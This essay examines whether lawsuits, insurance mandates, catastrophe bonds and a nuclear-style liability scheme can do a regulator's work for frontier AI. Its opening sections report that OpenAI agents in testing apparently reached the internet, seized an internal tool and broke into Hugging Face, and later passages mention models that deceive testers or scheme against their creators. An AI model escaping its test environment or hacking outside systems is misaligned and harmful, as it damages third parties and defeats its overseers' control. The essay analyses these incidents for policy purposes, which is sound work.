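Hacking statutes allow some private claims, but the main federal statute covers people who "intentionally" enter a computer without permission. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that this body of law assumes a human meant to break in, and that Congress may need to act. Criminal charges also look unlikely to succeed. Law professor Ryan Calo told AFP that prosecutors would have to show at least recklessness (*When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, The Straits Times).

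That leaves negligence, for which Weil thinks Hugging Face's best argument would be that OpenAI should not have relaxed the safeguards. He doubts that relaxing them was unreasonable, since the test was meant to measure what a less restricted model could do. He was writing in July, and later evidence is worse for OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises a court complaint based largely on two August reports, one by OpenAI and one by the research group METR. According to the complaint, agents had found a route to the internet by 26 May and took control of an internal software tool on 26 June. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later, and the agents reached Hugging Face within the week. If a court accepted this account, a plaintiff could much more easily show that OpenAI could have foreseen the break-in and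 should have stopped the tests.

Hugging Face might not recover much, however. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents got into five customer datasets, all apparently linked to tests of hacking skill, and that Hugging Face found no effect on its other customers' material. Its losses probably came mostly from staff time, investigating the breach and replacing stolen credentials. American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial loss in negligence cases. OpenAI could also ask the court to reduce any award because the agents exploited two flaws in Hugging Face's own software.

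Hugging Face has chosen not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build better defences, and for complete records of what the models did, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian-language account of his CNN interview, reports that the company has about 200 employees and neither the means nor the wish for a long court fight with the largest AI developers, and that he thought cooperation mattered more. This is sensible for a small company, but it means that one of the clearest warnings so far has led to no claim for damages from its main victim, and a court cannot add punitive damages without such a claim.

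The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September because Hugging Face had not sued. It is suing under a California statute against unfair business practices, which requires it to show that it was itself injured. LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the break-in instead of doing their other work. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that diverted staff time can meet this requirement, so the claim has some chance. LASST wants a court order against further break-ins and unsafe development practices. It does not ask for damages, so winning would not make OpenAI pay for any harm.

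The case may still clarify the law. Since January 2026, another California statute has barred developers from arguing in their defence that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm", but that doesn't establish fault. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI's staff of causing the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST will have to prove this, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question.

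California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a larger suit on 16 November. He alleges unfair and misleading business practices and a public nuisance, meaning harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state does not have to show that it lost money in the break-in. The state wants OpenAI to change how it tests AI models and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two companies named, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court could count violations in other ways, such as by misleading statements to customers. But an order to change its practices would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fine.

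Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. Even if OpenAI wins, the break-in may make the next developer's defence harder. Calo expects it to be easier for plaintiffs to prove that such an incident was foreseeable "now that it's begun to happen".

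### Suits over chatbots

Most of the recent suits over AI safety concern conversations with chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who killed himself at 16, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had given him explicit instructions (860 AM The Answer, *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*). Seven more suits on behalf of teenagers and adults followed in November (MLex, *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts*, 2025). They allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was manipulative. A San Francisco court has since combined twelve product-liability and wrongful-death suits against the company into one proceeding, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which works for plaintiffs.

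Governments are suing too. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleging that they put "speed to market" ahead of safety, in the words of the state Attorney General's office. In September, Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent oversight, which is close to what a regulator would do. By November, at least eight states were suing over ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has also sued, claiming that OpenAI failed to report a user who later carried out a school shooting.

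These cases fit existing law better than the break-in does because they involve deaths, identifiable victims and a product that the public could use. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product-liability claims against the maker of a chatbot after her son's death (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*). The ruling came early in the case and did not find the chatbot defective, but it suggests that courts can hear such claims without a special AI statute. The suits give developers a strong reason to protect vulnerable users. They are less relevant to catastrophic risk, because a company can make a chatbot safer for teenagers without making its agents easier to contain.

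Private plaintiffs can also win large sums without help from officials. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. But copyright law lets a court award damages within a fixed range for each work without proof of the author's loss, and the case involved hundreds of thousands of works. Victims of an AI accident usually have no law that sets damages for them in this way.

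### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union has gone further by statute. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product whose maker must pay for harm from defects even if the maker was not careless. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and each member state has to write it into national law. Victims still have to show that a defect caused their loss. But a court can order the maker to hand over evidence, and it must presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also make presumptions in the victim's favour when the technology's complexity would make proof excessively difficult.

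Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive, because only individuals can, for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data that they do not use professionally. The directive also covers products on the market, not an unreleased model that escapes from a test. Makers can still defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state removes that defence. This defence protects developers most where the science is weakest, as it is for frontier AI. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make carelessness easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

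### The social media settlement

The largest recent example of lawsuits changing a technology company's behaviour is a settlement by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, 2026). The states had accused it of designing its apps to addict children and of hiding the risks, which Meta denies. It settled in the middle of a trial (Law360, *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*). A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion (AEI, *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026).

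Meta also accepted rules that a regulator could have imposed, and none of them required a new law from Congress. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block on night-time use and a ban on showing how many "likes" a minor's post has received. An independent auditor will have wide access to information and may speak directly to the attorneys general.

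But public officials brought the case, using consumer protection statutes and a federal children's privacy law that legislatures had already passed. The states did not sue until 2023, years after the apps became popular with children. The maximum payment is about $1.7 billion a year for ten years, with each year's payment equal to roughly 1 per cent of Meta's 2024 revenue. A company might accept that as a cost of doing business, and the changes to its apps may well affect it more.

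The settlement also binds only Meta. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap adopt similar measures, the two-hour limit falls to one hour and Meta's payments rise. This condition reduces Meta's competitive disadvantage if they refuse. An AI developer would face the same kind of disadvantage if it alone agreed to slower or more expensive testing.

Relying on state attorneys general is still different from relying on a single federal regulator. They hold separate offices, most are elected, and they belong to both parties. Florida's Republican attorney general and California's Democratic one have both sued OpenAI. If ten attorneys general each had a 20 per cent chance of suing over a serious incident, and decided independently, the chance that at least one would sue would be about 89 per cent. In practice their decisions are not independent, because they watch one another and often act together. The Pennsylvania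 Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that jointly demanded answers from OpenAI after the break-in. Even so, a federal administration that dislikes AI regulation cannot stop such suits by declining to act.

### What courts and legislatures still have to do

Judges have less freedom than regulators to do nothing. An agency can usually ignore a complaint, but a court has to rule once a plaintiff with a valid interest has sued. However, no case reaches court if a victim such as Hugging Face decides that suing is not worth it. A legislature could help by setting fixed damages for each unauthorised intrusion by an AI system, as copyright law does for each work infringed, or by letting nonprofits claim penalties on the public's behalf.

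Before developers know what liability they face, judges in the cases now in court will also have to decide questions such as whether an AI model counts as a product and what reasonable care means when testing one. State judges could go further and impose strict liability, but they cannot announce that rule before a suitable case reaches them. Deterrence depends on what a developer expects when it trains and tests a model. Weil himself therefore wants legislatures to enact strict liability and wider punitive damages in advance, and says he is not arguing for judges to create the system case by case.

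Courts may be unable to collect judgments from developers based abroad. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, above all the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, though he doubts that it is feasible. His approach also starts to fail if a government takes over the AI companies, and it would not cover some harms. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI responded by rushing out a dangerous system, no court would make Meta pay for the resulting harm. The approach also depends on Congress not passing a law that shields developers from these claims.

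## Can insurers do a regulator's work?

An AI developer's liability insurer loses money whenever the developer has to pay damages, so the insurer has a reason to find out how careful the developer is. It can raise its price or refuse cover without waiting for a regulator to act. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue point out in the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* that government regulators generally have no advantage in information and are not paid for performance.

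An insurer only cares about harm that somebody can make its client pay for. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state policy paper, warns that insurance probably won't work without liability. Insurers therefore depend on the courts, and the unsettled questions about who pays for AI accidents affect them too.

### How an insurer can change what a developer does

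Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that does $2 billion of harm to other people, and would owe damages for all of it. The expected harm is $20 million a year. A safety measure costing $5 million a year would halve the risk. An insurer that covered the full $2 billion would then expect to pay out $10 million a year less, so it would want the developer to adopt the measure.

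The most direct way for an insurer to encourage a developer to adopt the measure is to price by risk. If adopting it lowers the yearly premium by $10 million, the developer saves $5 million a year after paying for the measure. A deductible, the part of a loss that policyholders pay themselves, is a weaker incentive. With a deductible of 10 per cent, the developer would bear $200 million of a $2 billion loss, and halving the risk would save it only $1 million a year. The deductible would have to exceed half the loss before the measure paid for itself.

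An insurer that prices by risk has to inspect the developer to check that it has really adopted a safety measure. The insurer can also make the measure a condition of cover and refuse to pay claims if the developer doesn't comply. Or it can decline to insure the developer at all, which matters most when the law or the developer's customers require insurance.

Insurers also sometimes pay for research that no single policyholder would fund. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) gives the example of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers have funded since 1959 and whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades.

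Insurance can also make a developer less careful. Without insurance, the developer in the example would have bought the safety measure, because halving the risk would have saved it $10 million a year in expected damages. With full cover at a fixed premium, the measure saves it nothing, so it doesn't spend the $5 million. Economists use the term moral hazard for taking less care because someone else will pay for an accident.

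The insurer's tools may only restore the incentive for care that the policy took away. Even with perfect pricing, the developer saves the same $10 million by halving the risk as it would have without insurance. Insurance makes the public safer only if the developer would otherwise have been too careless, for instance because it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. A developer with only $500 million to lose would save $2.5 million a year by halving the risk, so it would not spend $5 million to do so. If the law required it to buy $2 billion of cover, priced by risk, halving the risk would save it the full $10 million in premiums.

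### Trout's framework

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) turns this point into a two-step test. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. He says he finished the research before joining and that the company did not pay for it, but his conclusions favour the industry he now works in.

Trout first asks how far companies fall short of reasonable care when they have no insurance. If they already take enough care, insurance can only make things worse. He expects little benefit where the victims are customers, because people tend to stop buying a product that hurts them, whereas outsiders can't punish a company that way. He expects more benefit for rare disasters than for frequent small accidents, since people neglect dangers they have never experienced. One of his examples of a rare disaster hurting outsiders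 is an AI model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. The break-in at Hugging Face seven months later was a much milder case of the same kind.

Frontier developers seem to have several reasons to take too little care. They are racing for a very large market. A company that pays for safety research bears the whole cost, while its rivals can copy the results. A disaster at one company would damage the reputation of all of them, so each would prefer that the others pay to prevent one. Some may also expect the government to rescue them. Trout adds that start-up founders tend to be overconfident, and that the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the risk.

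The second question is whether insurers are able and willing to correct this. They put more effort into a few large policies than into many small ones, and industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of their attention. Specialised insurers do better than general ones. Clear and strict liability also helps. An insurer can cut its costs by preventing accidents or by helping its client avoid blame, and strict liability makes avoiding blame less useful.

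The evidence Trout cites from other industries broadly fits this pattern. Insurance against large pollution accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, appears to have reduced harm, while insurance against frequent small pollution sometimes seems to have increased it. An American study found that drivers who let insurers monitor them in exchange for possible discounts were safer than average to begin with and then became 30 per cent safer. But insurers can judge a driver's braking much more easily than a developer's precautions against an AI model that deceives its testers.

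### A broad mandate and a deep one

Trout compares two laws that would make AI companies buy insurance. The broad, shallow one would cover many developers and many businesses that use their models, for all sorts of harm, up to about $100 million each. It would let insurers exclude catastrophes. He expects several insurers to compete, partly by charging too little to win clients and collect data on losses. They would wait for claims rather than study the technology first. The largest developers would insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that covers only its parent and has little independence from it. Developers would comply with the law without becoming much safer.

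The narrow, deep mandate would apply only to the few frontier developers and only to catastrophes listed in the law, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a strong financial rating. Insurers could not exclude the listed harms, and cover from a captive, an insurer owned by the developer itself, would not count. With that much money at stake, an insurer would need to study the risk before the first claim.

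Ordinary insurers would probably not sell such policies. Trout expects, based on his conversations with them, that a few would offer a few hundred million dollars of cover and almost none would go much beyond $500 million. He expects yearly premiums of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 per cent for typical cyber insurance. He would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer that its policyholders own. If they refused, the government could force existing insurers into a joint underwriting association, which pools a risk that none of them wants to cover alone. America's nuclear industry has both kinds of insurer.

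Trout prefers the mutual because it would return any surplus to its members and could borrow engineers from the developers, who employ most of the people able to judge the risk. Each member would help pay for the others' accidents, so each would want the others inspected. As the only insurer in its market, the mutual could also fund safety research without a competitor taking the benefit.

The developers might also share an interest in low premiums and gentle inspections, especially if they thought a catastrophe unlikely. Trout replies that no single company would control the board, but that doesn't help if most of the members want the same thing. Under a negligence standard, courts tend to judge a company's care by the practice of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can keep claims down by letting that practice stay lax. Trout accepts this, which is one reason he favours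 strict liability.

A mutual with so few members would also start out short of money. If five developers each paid 10 per cent of a $2 billion limit, the mutual would collect $1 billion a year and need two years to save enough for one full claim. Until then it would have to buy cover from other insurers or ask its members for more.

Even $2 billion is small beside the harm that worries Trout most. The $100 billion developer in the previous section would turn down a $3 billion measure that halved its 1 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe, because the measure would save it only $500 million. If the developer had a $2 billion policy priced by risk, the measure would save it another $10 million in premiums, which is still too little to change its decision. For the richest developers, the premium adds little to the incentive they already have from the threat of losing the whole company. Insurance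 could still make them safer through inspections, conditions of cover and shared research, if the insurer asks for measures they can afford.

### What happened with cyber insurance

In 2022 the law professors Daniel Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham questioned whether insurers often reduce harm. As Trout reports their argument, insurers in a competitive market have little reason to invest in prevention, because once one of them has made a client safer, a rival can offer that client a lower premium. They also see a deductible as an absence of insurance rather than an insurer's tool, since it works by leaving part of the loss with the policyholder. Trout himself cites studies of other failures, which found that insurers of company directors often did little to prevent misconduct and that insurers covering discrimination claims mostly coached employers on how to avoid lawsuits.

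Cyber insurance is probably the closest precedent for AI insurance. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how insurers tried for more than two decades to measure and reduce the risk of hacking, with poor results. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers could not tell how often they happened or what they cost. When insurers built up data from their own claims, attackers changed their methods. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many clients' premiums.

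Insurers also struggled to tell a careful client from a careless one. They relied on long questionnaires, which missed important details of how a company had set up its security. Many kept using them because a closer inspection might have driven clients to a competitor. Insurers mostly set premiums by a client's revenue or industry, so a company that spent more on security often paid no less. In the example above, the developer would spend $5 million on the safety measure and get no discount.

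Cyber insurers required common precautions such as encryption, but often lacked good evidence about which ones worked. This was partly because the lawyers they supplied after a break-in sometimes did not want anyone to record which defences had been in place, in case a plaintiff used the record in court. Avoiding a record lowered the client's liability but made it harder to learn from the attack. Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar behaviour with AI, and would rather have the government require companies to report risks and incidents.

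Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and they agree on some requirements, such as a second login check besides the password. He argues that AI insurers would not have to wait for accidents, because they can pay experts to attack a model and see how it fails. That should work for faults that appear in a test, but it is less reassuring for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Trout makes an exception for AI systems that scheme against their creators.

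He also argues that crude pricing still does some good. If premiums rise with a company's size or the number of systems it deploys, a developer pays more as it expands, however careful it is. Such a premium works like a tax on scale, which might slow the race between developers but would give them little reason to buy any particular safety measure.

Trout cites nuclear insurance and life insurers' cover for pandemics as evidence that insurers can price unfamiliar catastrophes. He thinks cyber insurers have also priced their risks fairly well, since they have stayed profitable despite major attacks. The 2017 NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 per cent of their premiums that year. He concludes that insurers do well with dangers they know about but can't measure precisely, and badly with those they haven't thought of, such as a terrorist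 attack on the scale of 11 September 2001. If a mandate named the catastrophes in advance, at least some of them would become dangers that insurers know about.

The cyber figures show that insurers can protect themselves, but not that they made their clients harder to hack. Trout concedes that good overall pricing is little evidence of how well insurers price each client, and that excluding the worst scenarios helps keep the business profitable. He blames the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 on the COVID-19 pandemic. He may be partly right, but Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the ransomware surge to 2019, before the pandemic. The two sides are closer on policy. Trout also wants companies to disclose more about their safeguards, and Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be quite effective at reducing losses.

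### The AI insurance market in 2026

Most business insurance policies in force were written before generative AI became widespread and do not mention it, so insurers may have to pay for AI accidents that their premiums didn't account for. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that the vast majority of the risk from AI agents falls under this "silent coverage". The report's many contributors include insurers and staff of Anthropic and OpenAI.

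Insurers have begun to remove coverage for AI losses. CSIS lists Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine, W.R. Berkley, Great American and Fairfax among those that have asked state regulators for permission to exclude these losses. The regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of such requests by April 2026. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording would rule out any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. The body that writes standard policy language for American insurers introduced an exclusion for generative AI in 2025, which took effect in January 2026. In July 2026 it confirmed that it was drafting another for AI agents. An insurer that has permission to use an exclusion may still choose not to use it. AIG says it has no current plans to use its own.

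A few insurers sell policies written for AI, with low limits. Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, covers up to $25 million per client for losses from causes such as false statements by an AI system. AIUC covers up to $50 million. The German reinsurer Munich Re agrees on a target accuracy with each client and pays if the AI system falls below it. These policies mostly suit businesses that use or sell AI products, rather than developers worried about a catastrophe.

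Frontier AI developers can't buy nearly enough insurance. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in October 2025. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone was five times that, and the company is paying it from its own funds. CSIS reports that both companies have considered captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure.

Insurers have no shared standard for judging whether an AI system is safe enough to cover. Munich Re tests performance itself, while Beazley asks clients how they govern their use of AI. Trout and colleagues want insurers to consider independent audits and use safety test results in setting prices. They point to Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, and which developed standards for electrical equipment. A standard for AI agents would need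 constant revision, because the length of task they can complete is doubling about every four months, whereas electrical faults changed little from year to year.

Insurers have good reason to be reluctant. Trout and colleagues found that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of business deployments, so a fault in one model could cause losses at thousands of clients on the same day. Insurers normally rely on most of their clients having no accident in a given year. Restricted releases such as Anthropic's Mythos also leave insurers unable to evaluate frontier models, according to an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, cited by CSIS.

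Trout and colleagues think businesses could buy billions of dollars of insurance for AI agents by 2030 if insurers shared data on accidents and agreed on standards. They expect that insuring against catastrophes, such as a biological weapons attack or the loss of control over an AI system, will require separate institutions, which might include a mutual insurer, government support and catastrophe bonds.

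### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds pass a risk to investors instead of an insurer. Insurers and reinsurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI. A developer would set up a separate legal entity, which would hold investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly fee, called a coupon. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the entity would release some or all of the money to pay for the damage. Otherwise the investors would get it back when the bond matured.

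The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money in an average year and would want an extra return of four to six times that for taking the risk, which would make the coupon 10 to 14 per cent. The 2 per cent is a guess, since nobody has data on AI catastrophes.

Suppose investors put up $100 million at a coupon of 12 per cent. The developer pays them $12 million a year for three years. In the fourth year, before the next coupon is due, one of its AI systems damages a power grid, and a court awards the victims $160 million. The entity pays out its $100 million, and the developer owes the other $60 million. The investors have lost $100 million and received $36 million in coupons. The victims get the $100 million even if the developer has gone bankrupt, because the entity already held the money before the accident.

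Somebody has to decide that the catastrophe has happened, and the bond's terms can assign this in different ways:

- A court decides, if the trigger is an award of damages. This is the most accurate method, but victims and investors might wait years for a final judgment.
- Whoever measures the event decides, if the trigger is something like an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources. Victims would get their money faster, but the measurement might depend on the developer's own records.
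- Whoever adds up the losses decides, if the trigger is a total for AI accidents across the whole industry. Nobody would have to prove which developer was at fault, but a careful developer's bond could then pay out because of a careless rival.

AI Frontiers suggests combining the first two. In the example, if a measurement showed that the AI system had reached the grid's controls, the $100 million would move into escrow, where neither side could touch it, and the entity would release it once a court found the developer liable. This protects the money during the lawsuit, but payment still depends on a court's ruling. The proposal also relies on independent auditors to check the trigger criteria but does not specify who would appoint them.

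To encourage safety, the coupon would depend on an independent rating of each developer's precautions. If a better rating reduced the coupon from 14 to 10 per cent, a developer with a $100 million bond would save $4 million a year. That would pay for some improvements, but it is small compared with the hundreds of millions a year that frontier developers already spend on safety research and compliance, according to the proposal. By the proposal's estimates, five developers paying $10 million each could support bonds worth $350 million to $500 million in total, and the market might reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

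According to the proposal, investors' refusal to buy at a plausible price would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also refuse because an AI catastrophe would probably bring down the price of technology shares, so the bond would lose money just when their other investments were falling.

### Why a mandate is needed

A developer has little reason to buy insurance against a catastrophe that would bankrupt it, because the premiums would protect victims it could not otherwise compensate. An overconfident developer will think the premiums too high, and one that pays them while its rivals don't is at a disadvantage. Insurers would rather exclude the risk from their policies than study it. Developers could voluntarily form a mutual insurer, and Trout suggests that the government might start by telling them it would not oppose one. But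 he expects that the most useful kind of insurance will not appear unless a law requires it.

That law would have to specify which developers and catastrophes it applied to, set the amount of cover and rule out captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. Insurance regulators would have to approve the new insurer, and courts or legislatures would first have to make developers liable. American states regulate insurance, so a state could in principle pass such a law without waiting for Congress. Once the law was in force, the insurer could inspect a developer, raise its premium or demand better safeguards without further decisions by officials.

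If insurance is mandatory, a developer that no insurer will cover has to stop development. The government would then have to enforce the halt against a company that might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and would be under pressure to lower the required cover or insure the developer itself. Trout says that stopping AI development completely for lack of insurance would be a "pyrrhic victory", and lawmakers would probably agree. A developer that expects lawmakers to give in has less reason to do what its insurer asks.

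## What does compulsory insurance for nuclear power show?

American nuclear power companies have had to carry liability insurance since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Proposals for compulsory AI insurance cite this law more than any other. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which compares frontier AI with several older industries, calls nuclear energy the "most direct parallel" because a failure in either could do more damage than ordinary compensation schemes can handle.

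Congress wanted money to be ready for the victims of an accident, but it also wanted private companies to build reactors. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 109-99*, it recognised that the possible damages would make insurance too expensive for those companies. In 1957 insurers offered $60 million of cover, though they had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million. The government promised to pay the next $500 million, and the law limited total liability to $560 million. Nearly 90 per cent of the money was therefore public, a share that has since fallen to zero for large reactors.

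### Who pays after an accident

The owner of each nuclear site must buy as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms, currently $500 million. If an accident costs more than that, the owner of every large reactor in the country has to contribute. These contributions are called retrospective premiums, because owners pay them only after an accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the maximum at about $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or $15 billion. With a 5 per cent surcharge and the site's own insurance, the most the industry can owe is about $16.3 billion.

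Suppose an accident does $8 billion of harm to the public. The site's insurers pay the first $500 million. The owners of the 95 reactors split the other $7.5 billion equally, at about $79 million per reactor, so the charge is the same for the safest reactor as for the most dangerous one. The law limits these payments to $24.7 million per reactor each year, so the last of the money would arrive in the fourth year. Collecting the full $16.3 billion would take almost seven years.

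Some accidents could cost more than the cap. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, collected plant owners' estimates of the worst accidents they had modelled. Estimated damage outside the plant ranged from about $6 billion to $57 billion. At the upper end, victims would have to ask Congress for about $40 billion, and the Act does not specify where Congress would find it. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has cost the public more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American cap for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion.

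European countries rely more on public money. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the Paris Convention, a treaty under which private insurance provides at least €700 million, national schemes at least €500 million more, and the member states together at least another €300 million.

### Why the operator pays for everyone

The operator's cover pays even if the accident was the fault of the company that designed the reactor or supplied a part. Lawyers call this channelling. Victims can bring their claims to one company without working out whom to sue, and suppliers don't have to fear bankruptcy. Channelling also lets insurers offer more cover. If the designer, the builder and the operator each had a separate policy, one accident could produce claims on all three, and insurers would have to hold money in reserve for each.

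Since 1966 the law has also removed most of the operator's legal defences after a severe release of radiation, which in effect makes the operator strictly liable. This applies only if the NRC declares the accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Arceneaux and colleagues explain that the declaration matters less than it once did because almost every state has since adopted strict liability for such accidents.

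### What the insurers inspected and what they paid

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that had 23 members in 2019, sells all the nuclear liability insurance in the United States. As a monopoly, it does not face the competition that discourages other insurers from investing in prevention.

The pool's engineers follow a plant through design, construction and operation. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* explains that they visit sites, gather the information used to set premiums, and recommend ways to make accidents less likely and less harmful. It describes these visits as a supplement to inspections by the NRC and by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body. Because all three organisations inspect the same plants, one cannot tell from the industry's safety record how much the insurers contributed.

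Nuclear premiums probably have little influence on safety. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average site paid about $1.5 million in 2025, or 0.3 per cent of the $500 million coverage limit. A 20 per cent discount would save the owner $300,000 a year, which is unlikely to decide whether it makes a major repair. Premiums could matter more for AI. Trout expects AI insurers to charge 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. At those rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, and the same discount would save the developer $24 million to $40 million.

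The largest test of the scheme came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Private insurers had $140 million of cover. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. They later settled a class action over residents' economic losses, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The insurers paid about $71 million in total, with $42 million going to compensation and $29 million to expenses.

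The insurers paid quickly, but the accident did little harm to the public and had no detectable effects on health. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $973 million, far more than the insurers paid out. Price-Anderson does not cover damage to the plant itself, and the NRC afterwards required owners to insure against that too. No American accident has exhausted a site's own insurance, so the retrospective premiums, which make up most of the $16.3 billion, remain untested.

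After the accident, the insurers raised the limit to $160 million. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, they raised it from $200 million to $300 million, although several companies left the pool. Arceneaux and colleagues credit the Act with making this stability possible, though much of their account of the insurance market comes from the pool itself. AI insurers, by contrast, have mostly responded to new risks by excluding them.

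### Trout's plan to copy the scheme

An earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), proposed similar rules for frontier AI. Developers would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law might define these by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the use of weapons such as biological agents, or an effect on critical infrastructure. Only the developer would be liable, up to a cap, and it would have to buy insurance.

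Trout expects insurers to form a pool like the nuclear one. Besides inspecting and advising developers, the pool might lobby for stricter regulation, which would reduce its losses. He thinks insurers might do this work better than public agencies currently can, but he does not claim they could fully replace regulation.

His two main reasons for the cap are that premiums would be prohibitive without one, and that a cap much above $200 billion would probably make developers do less rather than take more care. He also argues that a cap does not weaken deterrence if it is well above what the developer could pay anyway. This is true of a $200 billion cap for a developer worth $100 billion, but if the developer grows to be worth $500 billion, the cap protects $300 billion that it could otherwise lose in court. To preserve deterrence, the cap would have to rise with developers' wealth.

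Trout's plan also assigns liability differently from Price-Anderson, which makes the operator of a reactor liable and protects the company that designed it. Trout would instead make the AI developer, the equivalent of the designer, liable. A developer that runs a model on its own servers is also, in many respects, the operator. But if a business downloads a model and carelessly gives it control of a power grid, making only the developer liable would leave that business with little reason to fear lawsuits from victims. Trout accepts that the business could help prevent harm, but expects it to be able to do less as AI systems act more independently.

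### Friedman's shared liability

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would make all frontier developers pay when one of them causes a catastrophe and cannot cover the damages. He bases the proposal on state guaranty funds, through which American insurers cover the claims of an insurer that has failed. The scheme resembles Price-Anderson's retrospective premiums, except that safer developers would pay less.

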